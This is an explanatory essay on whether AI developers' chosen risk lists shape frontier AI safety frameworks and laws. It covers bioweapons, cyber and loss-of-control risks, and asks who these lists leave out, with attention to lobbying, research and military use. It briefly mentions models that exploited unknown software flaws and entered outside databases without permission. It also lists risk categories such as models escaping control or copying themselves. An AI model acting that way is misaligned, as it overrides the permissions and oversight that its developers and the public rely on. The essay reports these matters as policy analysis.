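# Who Is Left Out When AI Safety Rules Follow the Risks That Developers Choose

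## What it means to be left out of an AI safety agenda

An AI safety agenda is the set of dangers from artificial intelligence that companies and governments commit to test for, report on or guard against. For the most advanced AI models, the list is short, consisting mainly of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Developers began including these dangers in their safety policies in 2023, and lawmakers in the European Union and some US states have since written rules that cover many of the same dangers. These policies and rules contain little about people whom AI is likely to harm in other ways, such as through a wrongly chosen target in a war or a fabricated sexual image.

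### Frontier developers and their frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse images and do many other jobs. US state laws define the category by how much computing power a company uses in training, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all exceed the threshold.

A frontier safety framework is a policy stating which severe risks an AI developer tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish one. Twelve companies published or updated a framework during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from nominees of more than thirty countries and international bodies. In December 2025, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu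 AI, were still listed as having published nothing in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do.

A framework works through if-then commitments. A company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, tests its models, and promises specific measures if a model reaches the threshold. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make and release a biological weapon, the company will tighten security around the model, monitor users and restrict what they can do with it. These promises have had some effect. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would give novices this kind of help, so they released them with heavier safeguards as a precaution.

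It matters which risks a company lists. Bengio and colleagues found that most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority also cover unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. In 2025, several developers added harmful manipulation of people, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping itself running).

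Of the twelve company frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, eleven list biological or chemical weapons, eleven list some form of cyberattack, and nine list autonomy, loss of control or the automation of AI research. Only two, from the chip maker NVIDIA and the Canadian developer Cohere, list discrimination, and only Cohere's lists child sexual exploitation. The frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent, although both are prominent risks. NVIDIA and Cohere also differ from the other companies in a separate comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, because they stress risks in particular domains while the others focus almost entirely on catastrophic risks.

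The lists do change. The table has version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, but Anthropic has issued five more versions since, the latest numbered 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Most frameworks, however, work from categories fixed in advance and lack any method for discovering what is missing from them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

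Longer lists did not go with higher scores, either. Cohere had one of the broadest lists but scored lowest, at 8 per cent, while Anthropic had a narrower list and scored highest, at 34 per cent. Some of that gap may reflect the measure used, since Stelling and colleagues assessed how well companies manage catastrophic risk in particular. Even so, a company can name a harm and promise very little about it.

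### Power over what gets discussed

Agenda-setting means deciding which problems get considered, before anyone decides what to do about them. Political scientists developed the idea more than sixty years ago, with American parties and small towns in mind.

Schattschneider (1957) argued in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* that a modern society contains billions of potential conflicts, but only a few become significant. Organisations select which ones, because legislatures, parties and agencies have rules and habits that suit some disputes and stifle others. Schattschneider summarised this as "organization is the mobilization of bias", and later wrote in *The Displacement of Conflicts* (1960) that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out". One of the surest ways to stifle a dispute is to provide no arena for it and give no public agency the power to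 deal with it.

Conflicts also compete with one another, and intense ones crowd out milder ones. On this account, the greatest danger to a cause is a bigger, unrelated conflict that draws public attention away from it. A dispute over whether AI could help someone kill millions will tend to push aside a dispute over a wrongly refused loan, even if nobody wishes the loan applicant harm.

Schattschneider thought selection was unavoidable, though. He argued that a political system that tried to exploit every tension in the community would destroy itself, and that institutions exist to choose among conflicts. A short list of AI risks is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing. A complaint about the list has to concern how the risks were chosen or what happened to the people left out.

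In the early 1960s, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz took up Schattschneider's phrase in an argument with colleagues who measured power by who prevailed in actual decisions. That method misses every issue that never reaches a decision. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963), which develops an article from the previous year, defines nondecision-making as the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by influencing a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. This differs from deciding not to act, as a council does when it debates a complaint and rejects it. If the people with the complaint never raise it because they know it would get nowhere, it goes unaddressed without the council deciding anything.

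Their example came from a study of a small town called Springdale. The school administrators there had basic grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it traditionally settled every issue unanimously, and that most of its leaders were not professionals like them. So they kept quiet, even though nobody had ruled against them.

Bachrach and Baratz argued that researchers can study a nondecision, even though it is invisible, by identifying the latent issue and the rules and habits that suppress it. For AI, that means looking for harms that people already suffer or have good reason to fear, and then for whatever kept those harms off the lists of risks.

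Some omissions are open decisions. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped all four from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They announced the change, gave their reasons and pointed to a United Nations scientific panel as one of the bodies considering the broader concerns. Readers who disagree with the choice can therefore see it and argue against it.

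Bachrach and Baratz also distinguished the reasons why one party goes along with another. Power, in their sense, requires a conflict of aims and a threat, while influence works without a threat. Authority is at work when people comply because a demand seems reasonable to them by their own values. A legislature that copies a company's list of risks for fear that the company will move its offices elsewhere has yielded to power. If it copies the list because the company's researchers know the models best and their reasons hold up, it has deferred to authority. Legislators may also defer to reasons that they assume exist but that nobody could supply, which Bachrach and Baratz called "false" authority. The text of the law could be the same in each case, so its overlap with company policy is not enough to tell which of these happened.

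### Why capture is a harder charge to prove

Critics of AI rules often speak of regulatory capture, which is a much stronger claim than agenda-setting. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the term only when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation from the public interest towards its own.

Anyone who alleges capture should, on their standard, show three things:

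- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Industry benefit alone does not show that a rule resulted from regulatory capture. The benefit could come from coincidence, a mistake, or bureaucratic drift, or the rule might serve both the public and the companies.

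In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, under which a federal commission regulated the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular clamour for supervision while supervising almost in name only, and that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Writers have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter shows only that one interested observer expected them to. Likewise, a leaked email in which an AI lobbyist looks forward to a friendly law would show only what the lobbyist expected.

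This standard will miss some real cases, because intent is hard to show. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false diagnoses are currently far more common than missed ones. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation worse, but still better for the public than no regulation. Strong capture does so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new one. Proving that an AI law was captured would therefore not be enough to justify repealing it.

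Agenda-setting is much easier to prove than capture. Bachrach and Baratz acknowledged that a community's leaders might suppress an issue "indirectly and unconsciously". A developer could shape what a law covers simply by being the first to publish a list of risks, if legislators wanted such a list and used it. This could happen without lobbying, and the public might even benefit. Dates, drafts and testimony could show whether it happened, but proving capture would also require evidence of intent and of damage to the public interest.

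### Consultation, coverage and remedy

Complaints about being left out run together at least three different things.

People are excluded from consultation when others write a rule without hearing from them. For example, a company might draft its framework with biologists and security engineers but never speak to anyone in the countries where most of its users live.

A person is left out of an AI safety agenda when its rules do not cover the harm done to them. Most frameworks, for example, do not list the harm a woman suffers when her former partner uses an AI tool to make sexual images of her.

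People are excluded from remedy when they have no way to complain or obtain compensation. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's law on frontier models allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. A fine punishes the company, but someone hurt by the violation still needs a separate route to compensation and may not have one.

A group can be left out in one of these ways and not the others. Nobody consulted most of the people who would die in an engineered pandemic, yet nearly every framework covers them. Consultation doesn't guarantee coverage either. Civil-society organisations, including the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Ada Lovelace Institute, were among the reviewers of the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, but its scope no longer included bias or privacy.

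People may also have a remedy for a harm that no AI rule mentions. NVIDIA's framework lists *unlawful* discrimination, which implies that some other law already forbids it, and a victim may be able to sue under that law whatever the framework contains. Sexual abuse of children is a crime in nearly every country, whether or not a developer includes it in a safety policy. A harm missing from a framework may still be covered by the company's usage policy, criminal law or the law of armed conflict, so a gap is a reason to check these before concluding that someone has no protection.

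### The question in two parts

The question has two parts. The first is whether developers' choices determine what the law covers, or whether companies and legislators arrived at similar lists of risks for their own reasons. The second is whether the people left out of those lists are protected in some other way. Answering one does not settle the other. Developers might have supplied the list while older laws protect everyone it leaves out, or legislators might have reached the list independently and left some people with no protection.

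Four groups have the most at stake when an AI safety agenda leaves people out: members of the armed forces who use AI systems or rely on their output, civilians in the places where those forces fight, people outside the countries whose laws and companies govern the models, and people within those countries who suffer injuries too small or too scattered to count as a catastrophe. The first two groups may have even less protection than the others, because some AI rules exempt military use.

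Opinion falls roughly into three camps. Defenders of the short list hold that rules for the most advanced models should concentrate on rare, enormous and perhaps irreversible harms, and leave the rest to other laws. Critics hold that developers have set the agenda, so the law covers the dangers they chose and neglects harms that people are already suffering. A third view, mainly about military use, is that governments should decide what armed forces may do with AI, and that companies should not set those limits by refusing to allow certain uses, even when their concerns are sound.

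## The case for a short list of catastrophic risks

People defend a short list of AI risks for different reasons. Some fear that AI could kill a great many people, and they want strict rules aimed at that danger. Others favor a short list mainly because they want as few rules as possible.

Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, sorts the wider debate about AI into three camps, following the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Accelerationists regard fast AI development as essential to economic and geopolitical leadership. Safetyists warn that AI could threaten human survival. Sceptics think such warnings distract from bias, fraud and disinformation. Safetyists and accelerationists may both prefer a narrow law to a broad one, but they disagree about what it should make companies do. In 2025, California considered Senate Bill 53, which mainly required developers to be open about catastrophic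 risks. Anthropic publicly supported it, while OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it.

Anthropic has also published one of the fullest statements of the safetyist case. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that large developers test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish the results and hire independent evaluators. A government agency could fine them and, under some of the options, stop them from releasing more models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this to aviation regulation, which keeps an aircraft on the ground until it passes its tests. Anthropic would have to obey these rules, so it has an interest in what they leave out, but its reasons could still be good.

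### Harms that nobody can undo

Anthropic chose its four risks because the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and because frontier models could plausibly enable it soon. If a hiring tool discriminates, its victims can sue, and a court can order the employer to stop using it and pay them. A pathogen spreads from person to person and evolves, so a small release can become a disaster without the attacker doing anything more. Rules against an engineered pandemic therefore have to work before the first case, so they can't be left to improve as cases come in, the way discrimination rules can.

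Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and its failed predecessor, SB 1047, denied that these risks were science fiction. He told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that people were already trying to do things like shut down the power grid or build a chemical weapon, and that the question was whether to let large AI models make it easier for them.

Even a small chance of a catastrophe can outweigh many lesser harms. Suppose AI adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a pandemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, although in most years nobody dies. These figures are invented, and the expected toll depends heavily on the probability, falling to ten deaths a year if the chance is one in a million.

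Experts disagree widely about how likely catastrophic AI risks are. Some thought such dangers were decades away and others thought they could arrive within months, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The California report also sorted AI risks by the evidence for them, drawing on the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. The evidence of harm was clear for scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. It was growing but still unclear for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

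So in mid-2025 the dangers on the short list had weaker evidence than many of the harms it left out. Bommasani and colleagues still thought governments should prepare for these dangers, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. The evidence has since become stronger, and the cyber risk is no longer hypothetical. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), could cite models that had exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission.

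Severity justifies having a list, but it doesn't explain why the list has these four entries. In the same essay, Amodei warns that AI could let someone seize power by surprise, that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders, and that a surveillance system could infer the most private details of every citizen's life. These dangers are as grave as a large cyberattack and could be as hard to reverse. Amodei proposes separate measures for them, including a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, but would let the government block a model only over the four listed risks.

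One reasonable defense of leaving some dangers off the list is that developers can't test for them. A laboratory test can show whether a model helps people make a virus, but it can't show whether a future government will misuse a model that works as intended. If that is the reason for the omissions, though, the list covers the grave risks that developers can test for, rather than the gravest risks.

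Selecting risks by severity also requires a cut-off. In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened very large-scale harm. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that this threshold would exclude a model likely to kill only a few people, as well as AI-powered fraud of any size. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the threshold came from California law, that companies would still be liable for smaller harms, and that it was probably time to revisit the threshold.

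The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mowshowitz worries about catastrophe too, but still thinks the threshold is too high. A recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, would not have met it, although Mowshowitz thinks any reasonable person would want a company to report such an incident. Even people who care only about catastrophes would miss warnings under a rule that leaves out near misses.

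### Protection for people the list never mentions

Probably the best answer to the complaint that the short list leaves people out is that it protects nearly everyone from the dangers it covers. A pandemic would kill soldiers, civilians in war zones and people in countries with no AI law. Someone in Lagos who has never heard of a frontier safety framework is safer if a company in San Francisco stops its model from helping a bioterrorist.

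The second half of Anthropic's framework recommends better systems for spotting new pathogens, research on antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and measures to stop diseases spreading through the air in schools and hospitals. All of these would also help against natural outbreaks. For cybersecurity, Anthropic wants governments to pay to maintain open-source software, which people use all over the world, and to send engineers to water utilities, school districts and rural electricity cooperatives that can't afford their own defences. Many people whom a definition of catastrophic risk would never mention depend on those services.

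If a company refuses to help an attacker, people in every country benefit, but stockpiled respirators protect only the people who can get them. Anthropic recommends both national and international stockpiles, but it wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government, which can't be expected to equip hospital staff in Lagos.

The larger problem is that the list protects everyone only from the harms on it. Testing whether a model can help make biological weapons does nothing for a family whose house a decision-support system wrongly marks as a target, and little for the officer relying on that system. Testing whether a model evades its developer's control doesn't measure whether it can tell a school from a barracks in a satellite image.

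Rules can also protect people who had no say in shaping them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS that compares nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals, found that many of the same companies, academics and civil-society groups had shaped the rules in the United States and Europe, while voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent.

### What developers know

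In *Debatable*, a feature for the news site Semafor, Chalfant (2026) asked three people how much AI companies should influence their own regulation. Vivek Chilukuri, who runs the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security, thought the real problem was ignorance in government. He said officials often "don't know what questions to ask", while companies know what new models can do, how well the safety tests work and how training methods are changing. He thought rules written without this knowledge would fail at best and could do harm.

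Nathan Leamer made a similar argument, warning that a government that shuts industry out will write "ignorant policy" that is obsolete almost as soon as it is written. Leamer runs Build American AI, a group affiliated with a political fund that supports the AI industry. Chilukuri, by contrast, wanted the government to regulate urgently, and complained that campaign money and the revolving door between government and business had undermined the trust this would require.

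SB 1047 identified dangerous models partly by the amount of computing used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. That measure was already becoming a worse guide to what a model could do when the bill was vetoed. Around that time, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing after training, while it worked on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, another Carnegie paper, that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

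Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that covering too many risks could divert the few people in government who understand frontier AI from the most worrying ones. A regulator with twenty engineers, for example, might do a decent job on biological weapons but a poor job if it tried to cover every risk.

All of this is a good argument for listening to developers, but a much weaker one for letting them decide what goes on the list. Amodei writes that when Anthropic gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, items that mattered little were liable to take up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turned out not to be on the list. This happened several times. Anthropic could revise its policy, but a legislature would find it much harder to revise a law. If the people who know the models best keep missing major risks, a law shouldn't treat their current list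 as settled.

Developers also know more about models than about the people whom models affect. Chilukuri says companies know about capabilities, tests and training. A benefits claimant knows what happens when a computer wrongly stops a payment, and an artillery officer knows how much time he has to question a suggested target. Deciding which of these harms the law should recognize is partly a moral and political choice, and engineering skill gives nobody special authority to make it.

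The third person Chalfant consulted, Jeff Hauser of the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, made roughly the same distinction. He wanted the government to collect as much information as possible from AI companies but not to let them write the rules. Even Leamer said that academics, government and voters all had a necessary role.

Carnegie proposes trusting companies but checking up on them. Under the approach Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify their claims. Bommasani and colleagues reached this position after studying tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research, and oil companies, whose internal documents recorded the risks of climate change. They did not accuse AI companies of similar motives, but concluded that governments should use industry's expertise without relying on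 its word.

The pool of experts is small, which makes independent checking harder. Since working on the 2026 Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California agency that receives incident reports under SB 53. Some of the people who advise governments on checking AI companies now work for those companies, though this doesn't show that anyone's judgement was biased.

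Verification can also miss harms that a company didn't list, because an auditor can check whether the company has handled its biological risk properly without ever learning about them. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, a system for reporting harms after a model's release that could pass problems to whichever regulator already had the power to deal with them. SB 53 includes incident reporting, but Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) note in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the threshold for reporting is high and that earlier drafts would have covered more incidents.

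Anthropic's framework has a similar gap. It calls for civil society to advise on an annual review of which developers the rules should cover. It also says the list of risks may need to change as understanding of AI capabilities improves, but it provides no procedure for changing the list, so a group representing victims of some other harm would have nowhere to apply to have that harm added.

### Leaving the rest to other laws

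Narrow rules look much less harsh if other laws deal with the risks they leave out. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to new kinds of risk from the most advanced systems. They note that many other misuses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal, and accept that some may need separate new laws.

Specialised laws can also fit a problem better. A state education department knows more about school counselling than a frontier AI regulator would, and Nevada has banned schools from using AI to do a counsellor's job. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), California's governor wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous thirty days. The legislature's proposals that year covered deepfakes, online privacy and disruption at work, among other things.

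Anthropic divides the work similarly, putting its ideas on job losses in a separate economic framework. It also wants any federal law on catastrophic risk to override state law only in a "surgical" way, leaving child safety and consumer protection to the states, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. International humanitarian law has separate rules for war, though they may not protect civilians in practice.

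This argument works only if the other laws exist, apply to AI and stay in force. Amodei describes a gap in current US law that he wants Congress to close. Government agencies can buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk, and AI makes that analysis far more revealing. Until Congress closes the gap, leaving surveillance off the list because privacy law will handle it leaves people unprotected from this kind of analysis.

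The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Republicans in Congress also tried and failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. These measures covered more than catastrophic risk, so they could remove the other laws that a narrow federal statute would rely on.

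Anthropic's own draft bill would override certain state laws, including some in California, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Cimino responded that the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and preserved their common law on liability, and that Anthropic would revise the text to better match its intentions. How much the bill would override matters more here than how many risks it lists. Someone who wants a narrow law because other laws cover the remaining risks has to defend those laws too, unlike someone who wants few rules of any kind.

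### What a legislature will pass

A broad bill protects nobody if it fails, and supporters of narrow rules often cite California as proof. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Cloud-computing companies would have had to check who their customers were, and the state attorney general could have sued for damages. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which has none of these liability, shutdown or cloud-computing rules. CSIS found that in other US states, too, the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies were already doing became law.

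Newsom's reasons don't quite fit this lesson, however. In his veto message, he objected that SB 1047 judged models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He did not object that the bill covered too many kinds of harm. If anything, a law that met his second objection would focus more on ordinary uses of AI, such as decisions about loans or medical care.

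SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's broad clause about grave harm to public safety, but it added loss of control to the list of risks. The duties changed much more than the list did. Legislators added compulsory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed them before passing it. This is good evidence that lighter duties made the bill easier to pass, but it gives little indication of whether a longer list would have kept it from passing.

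The EU's rules for advanced models also cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. CSIS still judged SB 1047 much more demanding than the EU's AI Act, whose negotiators never seriously considered a compulsory shutdown power. The EU's law therefore covers more risks but imposes lighter duties. Such a law may be harder to pass in the United States, but legislators can decide how many risks to cover separately from how strict the duties should be.

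Judging feasibility by what companies will tolerate is also dangerous. A drafter who leaves out a harm because the industry would kill the bill is acting much like Springdale's school administrators, who kept quiet. The omission may be sensible, but nobody can infer from it whether the harm should have been included.

What legislatures are willing to pass also changes. In 2026, Illinois approved a frontier AI law that kept the compulsory outside audits that California and New York had dropped. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked that October, some of the sharpest criticism came from people who wanted stronger rules against catastrophe. Mowshowitz collected several reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Ramakrishnan, who had argued for rules confined to frontier risks, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for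 Law & AI found it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, and thought that new bills should go further now that politics had shifted towards safety. Bullock and Mowshowitz both wanted stronger enforcement of rules against the same few dangers, which would do little for people harmed in other ways.

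## The case that developers have set the agenda

Critics of the short list argue that even people who want tougher laws debate the same few dangers because AI companies had already settled which dangers counted. The companies run the tests and do much of the influential research. They publish the safety policies that laws then require, send lobbyists and experts to the people who draft those laws, and issue the warnings that get wide news coverage. These activities reinforce one another. For example, a legislator who has read about engineered viruses will want a test for them, and a company will already have one.

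For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people close to AI policy about how companies influence it. Most interviewees were American, and they included a congressional staffer, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee looked at a table of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10 and control of information in 9.

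The interviews took place before any US state had a frontier AI law, the sample wasn't random, and interviewees who picked from a prepared table may have named things they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Much of the agenda-setting the interviewees described consisted of arguing against any regulation, for example by claiming that rules would make the United States lose its race with China, rather than promoting a list of catastrophes. One AI ethics researcher came close to the critics' complaint, saying that attention to text and image generation lets police, military and surveillance uses go ignored, and that companies treat those uses as nothing to do with them. Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy.

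### Research and tests

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 of these as papers about safety and reliability. The universities wrote 795 of the safety and reliability papers and the companies wrote 383, although critics sometimes say that companies produce most AI safety research.

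However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities. Their most influential papers were about training models to behave as intended and testing them, mostly before release.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses and effects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 67 company papers, or 4 per cent, touched on any of them, after an adjustment for joint authorship. Eight were about misinformation, compared with 53 from the universities. Neither group had a paper on addiction to AI systems or the relationships people form with them. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that policymakers overlook addiction and the loss of skills, partly because of technology companies' power over how everyone else understands AI safety.

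The universities did only slightly better, at 6 per cent. If academics neglect the same subjects, company control may not be the main reason. But universities aren't fully independent of companies, which fund university laboratories and own the computing power needed for research on large models. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that gives great weight to unlikely but enormous disasters. They think this philosophy spread from companies to universities. Their keywords didn't cover war or surveillance, so their figures can't show whether companies neglect those subjects too.

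Citations measure influence over other researchers, but tests probably affect legislators more directly, because a law can hardly require a test that nobody knows how to run. Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US agency that tests models companies submit voluntarily. In September 2026, he told the Associated Press that the companies weren't asking for more CAISI oversight. According to the story, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, they were promising to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators. Stosz now works for Transluce, one of the evaluators that have tested these companies' systems.

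Anthropic's draft federal bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, but developers could still pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. According to CNA, evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent "enumerated risk". The list of risks would therefore determine which findings evaluators had to report urgently.

### Company policies as a first draft

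One think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that Anthropic's first safety policy and AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House had in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies have a commercial motive, since a law requiring what they already do would spare them new costs while their competitors had to catch up. Wei and colleagues add that voluntary rules can often benefit the public.

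Overlap between the frameworks and the state laws doesn't show who copied whom, but Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. A spokesperson says Anthropic's draft federal bill represents the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework.

That bill would let the government block a model over any of the framework's four risks except automated research. Mother Jones reported that the model would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Anthropic defended this threshold by saying that it came from California law, but the company had helped to pass that law. Once one legislature has adopted a definition, a company can present it to the next as established practice, though the next legislature doesn't have to accept it.

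Companies have also made rules for themselves. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord at the White House promising internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objected that no public authority would receive reports or punish a company for breaking its promises.

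OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning a standards body too. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but said the dispute was over who writes them, as Taha reported in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*. Cohere competes with these companies, so it has commercial reasons to complain, but its framework also lists discrimination, which their frameworks leave out.

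### Lobbyists, staff and campaign money

Companies can send far more people to meet officials than anyone else can. Industry organisations hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In the same year, AI companies and their allies accounted for 77 per cent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI.

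Companies also help pay for technical staff in government. The former congressional staffer said offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme regulation, which could mean either better laws or weaker ones. The staffer also thought companies preferred to argue over technical details, where they have the best figures, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. A group that represents benefits claimants but employs no engineers will struggle to join such an argument.

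From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, though their different accounting methods mean the amounts aren't strictly comparable. Only some of the lobbying concerned catastrophic risks. Infobae found that OpenAI had discussed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, while Anthropic's subjects included children's online safety and who should pay for the electricity that data centres use. According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, thought the companies wanted government support for the industry as much as they wanted to deter regulation. The spending shows that companies have access, but not how a particular danger gets onto a list of risks.

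Campaign spending helps the critics' case even less, because companies and their investors funded both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million. Public First Action, which wants more oversight of AI, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted only federal regulation, while Anthropic also supported stricter state laws.

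A group funded mainly by Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had backed AI regulation, and he lost his race for Congress. But most of the Republicans whom AI funds had supported lost in November 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These campaigns were mainly about how strictly to regulate AI and which level of government should do it. Neither side asked voters whether a frontier law should cover discrimination or mistakes in choosing military targets.

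### Warnings that fill the news

Companies may influence the agenda more easily by frightening people. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of one another on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's leaders warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

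Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, had already criticised an earlier round of warnings in the Associated Press story. She said that people were once again discussing existential risk while neglecting present dangers, and noted that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. On this view, the companies are more comfortable with talk of future threats than with talk of warfare, mass surveillance or the environmental effects of data centres. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI's said that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models, but neither addressed the point about military use.

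Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) calls this kind of influence "narrative power". A company with enough standing repeats a compelling story until its description of the problem seems natural. Schattschneider's account of how big conflicts crowd out smaller ones would predict a similar result.

It is harder to show that the warnings have displaced other concerns. Many voters still worried about data centres before the midterms, and the Federal Trade Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their privacy policies as well as their safety incidents. California passed its narrower 2024 AI laws during the fight over SB 1047. However, none of these cases concerns military use, which was Shoker's example.

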